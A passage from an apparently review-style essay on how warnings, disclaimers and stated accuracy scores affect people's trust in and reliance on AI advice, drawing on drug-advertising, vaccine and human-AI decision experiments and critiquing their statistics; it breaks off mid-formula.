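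The experiment changed five things at once, so it can't show whether the warnings caused the gain in trust. The texts also didn't name a source, so participants rated "the producers" without knowing who they were. The clinic manager, by contrast, knows that the company selling her the system wrote its card.

### Doubt that goes beyond the evidence

In 2025 the CDC, the main US public health agency, changed what it told the public about vaccines and autism. The old text reflected the scientific consensus that there is no link, while the new one emphasised that a link couldn't be ruled out. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), researchers divided nearly 3,000 Americans into a group that read the old text, a group that read the new text and a control group. People who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier and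 were less willing to be vaccinated. They also trusted the health authority less and were more inclined to accept conspiracy theories.

This result seems to be the opposite of what Petersen and colleagues found about trust. The most likely explanation is that their participants learned of specific drawbacks, whereas the new CDC text raised a possibility that research had given people little reason to take seriously. The Copenhagen researchers say they aren't arguing against openness, only that the uncertainty expressed should be proportional to the evidence. Their experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that people distrust an authority when it contradicts what they have long heard. Either way, the result is a counterexample to the idea that admitting uncertainty reliably earns trust.

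AI developers face a version of this problem when they write that they can't rule out a dangerous capability. A non-expert can't tell whether the model came close to demonstrating the capability in tests or nobody has designed a conclusive test. The wording is accurate in both cases, but only the first should make a reader much more worried.

### Longer lists of side effects

American rules from the late 1990s led to television commercials that list many side effects. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, suspected that the minor side effects make the major ones seem less alarming, an example of the dilution effect. Earlier research on this effect had mostly used irrelevant information, whereas a minor side effect such as dry mouth is relevant to someone choosing a drug but is weak evidence of danger.

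Researchers ran six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In the first, participants listened to a real commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78 seconds, and the other half heard a version that left out nausea, dry mouth and constipation, which made it three seconds shorter. Everyone then rated the severity of the side effects from 1 to 7. Later experiments used a print advertisement, a one-page table of benefits and harms, an advertising text with the side effects in the middle, and a bare list for an invented sleeping drug called Xylopinol.

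| Drug and format | People compared | Severity, major side effects only | Severity, minor ones added | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio | 804 | 5.62 | 5.43 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 400 | 4.41 | 4.09 | 0.25 |
| Abilify, one-page table | 399 | 5.74 | 5.33 | 0.37 |
| Concerta, advertising text | 452 | 5.47 | 5.13 | 0.30 |
| Xylopinol, bare list | 400 | 5.85 | 5.52 | 0.33 |

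The longer list produced the lower rating in each of these comparisons. Pooling them with the sixth experiment gave a *d* of 0.285, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.203 to 0.366. This effect is modest: a randomly chosen reader of the short list would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the long list about 58 times in 100. In *More risks can feel less risky*, a commentary published alongside the experiments, Zikmund-Fisher (2017) calls the result counterintuitive.

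Sivanathan and Kakkar's explanation is that people average the severity of side effects instead of adding it up. Suppose people would rate a drug's two side effects 9 and 8 out of 10 for severity. The sum is 17 and the average is 8.5. If the advertisement also lists two trivial side effects, rated 2 and 1, the sum rises to 20, correctly reflecting the added risks, but the average falls to 5. A reader who averages will therefore think the drug is much milder than if the advertisement had listed only the two serious side effects.

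People needn't count every item equally. In a weighted average,

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

each side effect has a severity $s_i$ and a weight $w_i$ for how much the reader attends to it. If the reader gives each major side effect ten times the weight of a minor one, the four-item list in the example averages 7.9 instead of 5. The small drops in the experiments suggest that real readers do something like this. Suppose participants put Xylopinol's two minor side effects, headache and dry mouth, at 2 out of 7. The fall from 5.85 to 5.52 would then mean that each counted about a fifth as much as one of the four major ones, such as suicidal thoughts or severe liver problems.

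If readers give more weight to what they notice, making the major side effects stand out should reduce dilution. A third group in the Xylopinol experiment saw the full list with the major side effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black. They rated severity at 5.84, almost the same as people who saw only the major ones, so the emphasis eliminated the dilution without removing any information. However, the red type might simply have alarmed people. To check this, the researchers would have needed another group that saw only the major side effects, also in red.

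Inattention is a less plausible explanation for dilution. People who heard the full Cymbalta commercial remembered more of its major side effects than those who heard the shorter one (3.18 versus 2.78), yet they still rated the drug as milder. The order of the side effects doesn't seem to explain it either, since a separate check found no significant difference between listing the weak ones first and listing them last.

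A person asked how serious a drug's side effects are might fairly describe the typical one, which is milder on the longer list. But in four of the experiments, Sivanathan and Kakkar also asked about the overall risk of using the drug, which extra side effects can't reduce. The longer list lowered those ratings too, by about 0.3 points each time. Some people may also believe that stronger drugs have more severe side effects. When the researchers adjusted for this belief, the difference in severity ratings narrowly missed the usual significance threshold in the Cymbalta and Lunesta experiments (p = 0.063 and p = 0.053) but remained significant in the Concerta and Xylopinol experiments.

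The evidence that dilution made the drugs more attractive is weaker. Participants said how likely they would be to buy the drug, how effective they thought it was and what it should sell for. In the Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol experiments, the longer list had no significant direct effect on a score combining these answers. Sivanathan and Kakkar instead report an indirect effect, in which the longer list lowered judged severity and people who judged the side effects less severe found the drug more attractive. The researchers randomised which list people saw but not how severe they judged the side effects to be, so the link between severity and attractiveness is a correlation. It could partly reflect a general liking for the drug that improves both ratings. Participants also didn't have to choose a drug. The correct severity rating is unknown, so people who saw only the major side effects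 may have judged them too severely.

The same two researchers ran all six experiments, and they recruited participants for at least four of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The agreement among the six results is therefore less reassuring than it would be if they came from separate teams.

If the clinic manager averages the faults in a system card, a list of wrong doses, invented symptoms, odd date formats and clumsy phrasing would worry her less than the first two items alone. The effect of the weapons chapter is less clear. If she scores it as a severe danger, it will raise her average and make the system seem worse at clinical notes than it is. If she scores it as no danger to her patients, it will dilute her concern about the wrong doses, as the minor side effects did. Developers could guard against dilution by putting the serious faults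 first and making them more prominent than the minor ones.

### The drug facts box

The one-page table in the Abilify experiment was a drug facts box, a format Schwartz and Woloshin developed to show a drug's benefits and harms together. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch published trials of it in 2009 and found that it improved people's choices between drugs. *Effect of Information* used a similar table for the Moderna results, with figures for people who got the vaccine next to figures for people who didn't. The table showed, for instance, that nearly a fifth of people had injection-site pain even after a placebo.

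Of the five drugs in the table above, the one described in a facts box showed the largest dilution effect. This is compatible with the box's record of improving choices, because the two findings rest on different comparisons. The 2009 trials tested whether people do better with a facts box than with ordinary drug information. Sivanathan and Kakkar compared a box that included minor side effects with one that left them out, and asked participants for an overall impression of a single drug. A box with too many rows could still be much better than an advertisement.

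Someone choosing between two drugs may not need an overall impression. She can look at the row for the harm she cares about and see which drug causes less of it. The clinic manager could compare AI systems the same way if competing developers reported dose errors on the same test and in the same place. She couldn't do this with a list of one system's faults, even an honest one.

### No experiment shows both halves

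The experiments support two separate mechanisms. Petersen and colleagues provide evidence that openness about specific drawbacks makes the source more credible, and the nuclear experiment supports the same effect for a balanced text as a whole. Sivanathan and Kakkar provide evidence for dilution, which instead changes how people see the product.

| Change to the message | Trust in the source | View of the product | Willingness or support |
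|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a vaccine's bad features (Petersen and colleagues) | Rose | Not the main outcome | Fell |
| Balanced vaccine text (Kerr and colleagues) | No significant change | Not the main outcome | No significant change |
| Balanced nuclear text (Kerr and colleagues) | Rose | Not the main outcome | Lower than with the persuasive text |
| Stressing doubt about autism (University of Copenhagen) | Fell | Riskier | Fell |
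| Adding minor side effects (Sivanathan and Kakkar) | Not reported | Side effects less severe | No direct effect on attractiveness in three experiments |

Petersen and colleagues come closest to showing that warnings raise trust while making choices worse, but only if the people who were put off the vaccine should have accepted it. Sivanathan and Kakkar found a judgement that moved in the wrong direction, but didn't report whether people trusted the drug company more. Candour about a serious drawback made people less willing to use the product, whereas dilution should make them more willing.

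A long system card could in principle trigger both mechanisms at once. To test this, researchers would have to give readers either a short or a long list of true warnings, measure their trust in the developer, and then ask them to make a choice with a known right answer. Such a choice is hard to set up for vaccines and power stations, but easy for an AI that gives advice on questions the researchers have already answered.

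## Experiments on warnings attached to AI

To test warnings about AI, researchers plant errors in its advice, warn only some participants, and count how many errors each group accepts. Warned participants accept fewer errors in some experiments and about as many in others. There is little evidence that a warning makes people trust the AI more.

### A diagnostic aid with one blind spot

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Each picture of a tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the majority colour showed whether the patient was ill. Participants first had to pass a practice round without help. A simulated AI then labelled each of 60 samples "positive" or "negative". It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same close mix of colours (60 percent of one and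 40 percent of the other). After that, participants classified 25 more samples without the AI. Their errors on the close mix in this last phase show whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

In the first experiment, 175 university students each read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, read that 80 percent were correct, or saw no figure. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third also included a group that read the warning but received no advice.

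| Experiment and message | Errors on the close mix, AI on | Errors on the close mix, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never any AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend that developers state an error rate instead of an accuracy rate, because the "20% wrong" group made the fewest errors in the first experiment. Their statistics don't support this. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group with no figure in the second half of the AI phase, but that doesn't show that it did better than the "80% correct" group. When the two informed groups were compared directly, they did not differ significantly (p = 0.997, corrected for multiple comparisons).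 Vicente and Matute also describe earlier experiments by Kim and Song, who found no difference between the two wordings either, though both made people less trusting than no figure did.

After the task, students who had read no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22 percent on average, which was closer to the true 16.7 percent than the estimates of the "20% wrong" group (27 percent) or the "80% correct" group (35 percent). Yet the students without a figure had accepted the largest number of bad labels, so having a fairly accurate idea of how often the AI failed didn't help them notice when it was failing.

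The general warning cut errors by about 13 percentage points in the second experiment but by only 3 in the third, where the difference wasn't significant. The warning's wording was identical in both, and the only change in procedure was that a message in the third experiment told participants whether the AI was on. Chance may well explain most of the gap. The average reduction across both experiments was about 8 points.

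The third experiment gives clear evidence that an AI's bias can continue to affect people's decisions after they stop using it. People who had used the AI without a warning later misclassified 24 percent of the close samples on their own, compared with 6 percent for people who had never seen its advice. It is less certain that the warning prevents this. The warned group misclassified 15 percent, which Vicente and Matute take as a sign of protection because it was not significantly different from 6 percent, but it wasn't significantly different from 24 percent either. The second experiment is better evidence of protection, because warned participants did better across both phases. Some samples in the last phase had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and in the first two experiments the messages had no significant effect on how often people classified these in the direction of the AI's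 bias.

This task rewards caution. Suppose a participant follows the AI on a share $\gamma$ of the samples, picked without regard to where it fails. If the AI is right with probability $a$ and she is right with probability $h$ when working alone, her expected score is

$$S = \gamma a + (1-\gamma)h.$$

Following the AI less often raises people's scores whenever they are more accurate than the AI. In the third experiment, people without the AI got about 97 percent of the first 60 samples right, while the AI got 83 percent. Following the AI half the time would give 90 percent, and following it a quarter of the time would give 93.5 percent, so almost any warning that reduced reliance would have helped. In the hotel-review study, where the AI was far better than the participants, such a warning would have lowered scores.

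In the second experiment, however, warned participants rejected more of the AI's wrong labels without making noticeably more errors where it was right, so they did better than if they had ignored it at random. They could do this because they could see the cells themselves and needed only a reminder to look. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually has no comparable evidence to check.

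### The line under the chat box

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) is the most direct test of a standard chatbot disclaimer. In it, 186 medical students read three case descriptions, each written to fit two diagnoses. For each case, students chose one diagnosis, read an argument for the other that was attributed to ChatGPT, and could then switch. Half the students saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students switched in 15.9 percent of cases with the warning and 15.3 percent without it.

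The title is stronger than this result supports. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have roughly halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people typically give an adviser in such experiments, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. Both diagnoses were defensible, so switching was neither a good decision nor a bad one. The warning may have made students think harder. Among those who kept their first diagnosis, 60 percent of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51 percent of the others (p = 0.059).

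Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed such warnings in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, focusing on chatbots that speak for a company, hospital or public agency. Few studies have observed people using these chatbots in practice, so most of the 18 studies they tabulate come from related settings, such as AI-assisted search and quizzes. They conclude that general warnings, which are among the easiest remedies for an organisation to adopt, had the weakest and most mixed effects. The press covered the review in July 2026, for example in TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026).

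That conclusion rests on very few trials. One is the experiment with medical students. In another, Spearing and colleagues tried to discredit AI as a source before people read misinformation it had written. Participants then trusted AI less in general, but the misinformation influenced their reasoning about as much as before. In the third, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people advice from a language model on law-school logic questions and on estimating quantities from images. They tested three remedies for over-reliance, including a disclaimer that stayed on the screen. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but people generally got no better at separating good advice from bad, and in some versions they felt more confident after relying on the AI badly. The review doesn't include Vicente and Matute's experiments, the second of which is the best evidence that a general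 warning can work.

Blanchard and colleagues' distinction between doubting an AI's answer, checking it and acting on it helps explain why a warning might fail. They add that a check can miss the error. All 18 studies examined whether people acted on the AI's answers, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. When a warning doesn't change what people do, researchers therefore can't usually tell whether people overlooked the warning, believed it but didn't check the answer, or checked and found nothing. Bolder type could help only if people overlooked the warning. If they believed it but didn't check, they may need an easier way to do so, such as a link to the source.

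Even training much longer than a one-line warning can still leave people exposed to AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those offered ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors showed worse diagnostic reasoning than those offered error-free suggestions. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

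### Disclaimers read as candour

Readers might also take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the AI more because of it. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports such a "transparency paradox". The study's 52 participants, mostly young and highly educated, each rated about ten short texts, for 378 ratings in total. The texts were categorized as finance, medicine or AI-generated information, and a disclaimer appeared as a banner above the text, in small type below it, in bold below it, or not at all.

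Participants rated how much they trusted each text and how much the disclaimer had influenced them, both from 1 to 5. The average influence was 3.23 for small type, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, and placement had no significant effect. When there was no disclaimer, participants still gave its influence an average rating of 3.12. They evidently weren't rating the effect of something they had seen, so the other three averages are hard to interpret too.

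Testing for the paradox requires comparing trust in the AI texts with and without a disclaimer. Todkar reports only an average of 3.84 for all the AI texts together, which was about the same as for finance and lower than for medicine. The evidence for the paradox is a few open-ended remarks, such as one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits.

A reader's remark that a disclaimer raised their trust is decent evidence that some people react this way. It can't show that disclaimers raise trust overall, because other readers may lose trust without mentioning it. Suppose that out of 50 readers, 10 gain a point of trust because the warning seems honest, 20 lose a point because they take it literally, and the rest don't change. Average trust falls by 0.2 points, even though the 10 who felt reassured would truthfully say so if asked.

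The largest of these experiments to measure trust found that detailed warnings lowered it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 American adults the same five chatbot conversations about health. For 116 people, the only warning was the usual line saying that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk of language models with an example of a bad answer. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the line alone and 2.73 after the cards (*d* = 0.45). People who read the cards also rated the AI lower on competence, honesty and goodwill, and were less willing to act on its advice.

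This is some evidence against the paradox, but the experiment didn't quite test it. The researchers supplied the cards, so neither the AI nor its developer deserved credit for admitting anything. In the vaccine experiments, people came to trust the source of the information more. A closer test would put the same cards under a developer's name and measure trust in the developer and in the AI separately.

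Vicente and Matute's third experiment is closer to everyday use, since participants worked with the AI before rating it. On a scale from 1 to 9, trust in medical AI averaged 6.24 among those warned and 6.31 among those who weren't. The warned group that never used the AI averaged 5.79, perhaps because they had never seen it get anything right.

### Marking doubtful content or hiding it

A developer who can estimate how likely each statement is to be true can mark the doubtful ones or keep them from the user. In *Hide or Highlight* (2025), Do and Geyer tested these approaches on 148 people who read answers to questions. They compared a plain answer with versions that highlighted the less factual content, highlighted the more factual content, removed the doubtful content, or made it vague. People trusted the versions that removed the doubtful content or made it vague more than the others, and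 thought the answers were just as good.

Both outcomes are ratings, so they don't show whether people who saw the highlighting believed fewer false statements, which is the main reason for highlighting them.

The higher trust could be justified. Suppose an answer contains eight true statements and two false ones, and the developer's software flags both false ones and one true one. Removing all three leaves seven true statements, so a reader should trust the shortened answer more than the original. She loses one true statement, which may not matter much. But someone deciding whether to buy the system, like the clinic manager, also loses the evidence that it produced two false statements. Hiding errors could therefore improve decisions about single answers but worsen decisions about systems, and a developer that wants trust has a commercial reason to prefer hiding them.

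An earlier experiment suggests that marking errors can raise trust too. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people rated a model as more trustworthy when its answer displayed factuality scores, in any of six formats, than when the answer was plain. This supports a candour effect more strongly than Todkar's remarks do, but the scores also showed readers which parts were probably right, and that alone could have reassured them. People who had thought the plain answer inaccurate gained trust after seeing the scores, while those who had thought it accurate lost some. The scores may have corrected both groups, but people who give an unusually high or low first rating tend to give a more moderate one next time anyway, which would produce the same pattern.

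### Warnings people have seen before

Most chatbot users have seen the same disclaimer many times, whereas participants in these experiments usually see a warning for a few minutes at most. Disclaimers could plausibly lose whatever effect they start with as people get used to them (habituation), but these experiments provide almost no direct evidence of this.

Todkar suggests that participants had become blind to banners. For the AI texts, the average influence rating was 3.11 with a banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer, a negligible difference. Todkar didn't record whether participants looked at the banner or how often they had seen one before. Zhou and colleagues showed participants their cards once and leave open whether the drop in trust would last.

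Vicente and Matute provide some evidence about how long a single warning works. In their third experiment, both warned and unwarned participants made more errors on the close mix in the second half of the AI phase than in the first. One warning at the start evidently didn't keep people alert through 60 samples. In the first experiment, though, the group told that 20 percent of the advice was wrong stayed about equally careful throughout. A rise in errors could also come from growing confidence in an AI that is right five times out of six, rather than from habituation to the warning.

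A test of habituation would follow the same users for weeks, plant errors early and late, and compare a fixed disclaimer with one that varies. Users who stop reading the fixed disclaimer may not be making a mistake, since the same words appear beside correct and wrong answers and rereading them doesn't help tell the two apart. The risk is that users learn to skip that part of the screen and then miss a more specific warning when a developer puts one there.

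### Naming where the AI fails

People given a general warning can get better at choosing when to follow the AI only by checking for themselves, as they did with the tissue samples. A specific warning can show them which answers to doubt, like the list of 20 weak questions in the earlier example.

The best evidence that warnings about an AI's weak points work is an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, described in a review by Blanchard and colleagues. People working with an AI on three kinds of task read short descriptions of where it tended to fail. They caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately. Blanchard and colleagues call such warnings promising but note that the evidence is limited. None of the 18 studies they reviewed compared an error-prone type of content with a safer one in the same experiment, so it isn't known whether people naturally scrutinise content such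 as numbers and citations more than other content.

A warning can address a particular subject and still not help users decide which answers to check. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, half of the card sets described risks of language models in health and half described general risks, although the example conversations were about health in both. The health cards lowered trust further (*d* = 0.26), but someone with a medical question learns from them only that medical answers can be wrong, not which ones. Readers were no more confident about when to use an AI than people who had seen only the standard line (3.85 versus 3.97 out of 5). Many wrote that they would now verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. Confidence rose only among people who did well on a two-question quiz about language models. The experiment didn't score any decisions, so that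 confidence may have been misplaced.

Very detailed warnings don't guarantee better decisions either. Another remedy in Bo and colleagues' experiment highlighted individual words the model was uncertain about, and it generally didn't help people separate good advice from bad. A model can be uncertain about how to phrase a correct statement and confident in a false one, so highlighted words may be a poor guide to errors.

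A specific warning also has to be true of the user's system. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people who read that a model might be biased were less likely to trust it, even when it was fair. The clinic manager, for example, would need to know that the current version of her system still confuses milligrams with micrograms. With that warning, her doctors could check every dose against the prescription, but they might also assume that the rest of the note is safe and stop looking for invented symptoms.

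## What people do with a stated accuracy or capability score

Someone who reads a general warning learns that an AI makes mistakes, but not how many. An accuracy score fills that gap, and a reader who knows her own accuracy can use it to decide whether to follow the AI. Suppose she answers a yes-or-no question, then sees the AI's answer and may switch to it. When the two answers differ, exactly one is right. If the AI has accuracy $a$, she has accuracy $h$ and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the AI's answer is the right one is

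$$P = \frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + h(1-a)},$$

which is more than one half whenever $a$ is greater than $h$. A user who gets 65 percent right alone should therefore switch every time if the AI is 90 percent accurate (P = 0.83) and never if it is 60 percent accurate (P = 0.45), unless she has some way to tell which answers are wrong. In experiments, people do respond to scores, but much less sharply than this.

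### Stated accuracy and first-hand experience

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 Americans to predict whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. For each of 40 dates, participants read a profile, made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some read that the model had been 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent accurate on a large set of earlier daters, and others read no figure. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions, but the stated scores were all true because the researchers had built four models with these accuracies that agreed on all 40 dates.

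People told that the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate switched to its prediction more often than people told 60 or 70 percent or given no score. The stated score explained about 6 percent of the variation in how often people switched. Halfway through, participants saw how many of the first 20 dates they and the model had predicted correctly. The model's accuracy on these was always 80 percent. After that, the stated score explained only 1.4 percent of the variation. A bonus for correct answers made no significant difference in either half.

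Even with a high stated score, people used the model too little. No group switched to the model's answer in more than about 60 percent of disagreements. Fewer than 4 percent of participants matched the model's accuracy in the first half, so almost everyone would have done better by switching nearly every time.

People may have given the stated score too little weight after seeing the model's results. A model with 90 percent accuracy will get 16 or fewer out of 20 cases right about 13 percent of the time, so one bad batch is weak evidence against a score from a large test. A bad batch would be stronger evidence if the new cases differed from the test cases, as they often do when a clinic uses a model that its developer tested on exam questions.

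In a further experiment with 757 people, the model got either 55 or 100 percent of the first 20 dates right. Among people who saw it get 100 percent, those told its accuracy was 90 percent still followed it more than those told 60 percent. Among people who saw it get 55 percent, the two groups no longer differed significantly. This seems reasonable, since a model with 90 percent accuracy would do that badly in fewer than one in 10,000 batches of 20. But when Yin and colleagues compared stated scores of 50 and 90 percent among another 1,042 people, the higher score increased reliance even after a result of 55 percent. An inflated score can evidently still influence users after they have seen the model do badly.

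In the original experiment, the results screen also led people in every group to follow the model more, including those who had read that it was 95 percent accurate and then saw it score 80 percent. That group should have followed it less if they were comparing its results with the stated score. The more likely explanation is that people had discovered how poor their own predictions were. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to try a task alone before they use a model for it, so that they have something to compare the score with.

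### When a poor score raises reliance

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) reports the hotel-review experiment described earlier, in which people judged whether reviews were genuine or fake. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. People working alone got 51.1 percent right, about what guessing would achieve. Those who saw a machine's verdict got 61.9 percent right, and those who also saw a true statement that the machine was 87 percent accurate got 74.6 percent right.

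Lai and Tan then gave other groups the same verdicts with false accuracy scores of 70, 60 or 50 percent. Reliance fell only slightly as the claimed score fell. Even people who saw a score of 50 percent followed the machine more than people who saw no score, although 50 percent accuracy on a two-way choice is no better than chance. Adding "is correct 5 out of 10 times" to the statement reduced reliance by about 10 percent, to a level not significantly different from reliance without a score.

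Lai and Tan conclude that people find percentages hard to interpret, and that expressing them as frequencies helps. Alternatively, any technical detail may make a machine seem more credible. In the same study, people followed the machine's verdict 78.7 percent of the time when the screen highlighted the words that had most influenced it, and 73.4 percent of the time when the highlighted words were random. Even with random highlights, people followed the verdict significantly more often than when they saw it alone. An explanation can therefore raise reliance even if it contains no information about when the machine is right.

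However, this experiment isn't good evidence that frequencies improve decisions. The machine was actually 87 percent accurate, so people who misread the false score of 50 percent did better than people who saw no score. The frequency wording corrected the misreading and lowered accuracy by about 7 percent. People whose own judgement is no better than chance also lose no accuracy by following a machine that is right half the time. Lai and Tan tried the frequency wording only with the false scores of 50 and 60 percent, so their experiment doesn't show whether "9 out of 10" would make people rely more on a machine that was that accurate.

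A later experiment used a true score on a task that people could do fairly well. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 Americans to judge from census details whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants who read that the AI was 80 percent accurate, with an explanation of what this meant, had 31 percent higher odds of following it than participants who saw only its predictions. But the estimated increase in following was about the same when the AI was wrong as when it was right, and average scores barely differed (79.6 versus 79.0 percent). The overall score made people follow the AI more without helping them choose when to follow it. Difficulty choosing when to follow the AI was also the main source of lost accuracy in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the law-school questions.

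### The gap between expected and actual accuracy

People who haven't seen an AI's score still have some idea of how good it is. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when that idea is wrong. The 545 participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was GPT-4, and the researchers picked transcripts so that it was right on one, two or three of the five. Half the participants learned its score before deciding whether to switch.

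| AI's accuracy | Score disclosed | Switched to the AI's guess | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | No | 24% | 40% | 38% |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 42% | 44% |
| 60% | No | 25% | 38% | 48% |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 36% | 46% |

People who weren't shown a score switched answers about equally often whatever the AI's quality. The worst AI made them significantly less accurate than they were without help, while people who knew its score avoided this loss. The best AI raised both groups' accuracy by about 10 points.

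Disclosing the score made a significant difference to final accuracy only for the middling AI (44 versus 38 percent). With the worst AI, the two groups finished at 26 and 25 percent. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe people as recovering once they learned how poor that AI was, but this is true only relative to where each group started. The group without a score had begun with more correct guesses, probably by chance, and so had more to lose by switching. The drop in switching is firmer evidence that people used the scores.

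Their explanation is that people expected the AI to get about three out of five right in every condition, so a score of 60 percent matched their expectations, while a score of 20 or 40 percent was lower than they expected. In their model, someone without a score follows the AI if she expects it to be more accurate than she is. Once she has the score, she compares the AI's actual accuracy with her estimate of her own. Disclosure therefore changes her choice only when that estimate lies between the AI's expected and actual accuracy. If she expects 60 percent from the AI and 50 percent from herself, she won't follow it after seeing a score of 20 percent, but a score of 90 percent won't change her choice, since she would have followed it anyway.

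People who were asked for their expectations in advance, with a bonus for accuracy, also expected about 60 percent. These checks had only 30 people per group, and asking early seemed to change how often people switched to the worst AI. But the general explanation is plausible, and it implies that disclosure matters most for systems that are worse than the public thinks, whose developers have the least reason to publish a score voluntarily.

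The model also helps explain why the best AI didn't help more. People who had that AI put their own chance of being right at about 60 percent on average, but they were right only about 37 percent of the time. By their own estimate, an AI with a score of 60 percent was no better than they were. Always following it would have given them 60 percent correct answers, but they got only 46 to 48 percent right. This loss from underusing the good AI was larger than the loss that disclosure prevented with the bad one.

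### A 90 percent AI that people often ignored

Bhattacharya and colleagues did not test an AI that was better than people expected. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) tested a much better AI, and participants still made little use of it. They looked at photographs and computer-generated images of faces and judged which were real. People without help got about 56 percent right. Others saw an AI's verdict above each picture, sometimes with a true or false statement of the AI's accuracy. The researchers made up the verdicts for one AI so that 90 percent were right.

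| AI's real accuracy | Accuracy people read | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 55.8% | 60.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 60% | 90% (false) | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | None | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 60% (false) | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.4% | 65.2% |

People who were told, truthfully, that the AI was right 90 percent of the time agreed with it on only about two thirds of the pictures. They got 65.2 percent right, when they could have reached 90 percent by copying every verdict. Boyd and colleagues conclude that information about an AI's performance improves people's accuracy, but these people scored only 2 points higher than those who saw no figure. With about 50 people in each group and such widely varying scores, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

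Agreement was probably low partly because the fakes were so convincing. People working alone recognised only about a quarter of the faces from two of the newer generators as fake, so they judged these faces real more often than they did genuine photographs. An accurate AI contradicts people's strong but mistaken impression of these pictures, which makes its advice both more valuable and harder to accept. In an earlier part of the study, people agreed with the AI less often when its verdict was "fake" than when it was "real". Having to mark the parts of each face that supported their answer may also have encouraged people to trust their own judgement. They received a flat fee, so wrong answers did not reduce their pay.

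Participants seemed to notice when an AI was very inaccurate, even without seeing a score. When its verdicts were right only 10 percent of the time, participants agreed with 47.6 percent of them and still judged 56.6 percent of the pictures correctly. They could presumably tell from the easiest pictures that something was wrong. Most patients couldn't spot a bad medical chatbot this way, because they wouldn't recognise even its simpler mistakes.

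### Announcing superhuman ability

Developers sometimes announce that a system outperforms every human, a capability claim less detailed than a score. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) examines such an announcement in the strategy game StarCraft II. Most of its results come from players simulated with the Gemini language model. Only 32 people took part, divided among three skill levels and three conditions, which leaves three or four per group.

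The players rated a superhuman opponent from 1 to 5 after playing it. Beginners and experts trusted it more if they knew it was superhuman (4.80 versus 3.50 for beginners, 4.60 versus 3.25 for experts), but intermediate players trusted it less (3.00 versus 3.75). All three groups thought it was less fair if they knew. In groups this small, one unusual person can move an average by most of a point, so these differences are at best a reason to run a larger study.

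Results from simulated players cannot replace evidence from human players. In Chua and colleagues' study, simulated experts rated the AI as much fairer with disclosure than without it (3.45 versus 1.55), but the paper is inconsistent about whether the undisclosed opponent in this comparison was superhuman. It also describes the same statistical result for simulated experts as a rise in trust in one place and a fall in another. Trust here meant wanting another match or wanting to learn from the AI's play, neither of which involves deciding whether to accept its advice.

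### Scores for each kind of case

Separate scores for different kinds of case can show a user when to follow an AI and when to rely on herself. Let $q_k$ be the share of cases of kind $k$, and let $a_k$ and $h_k$ be the AI's accuracy and her own on those cases. The most that a breakdown can add to her accuracy, compared with knowing only the overall figures, is

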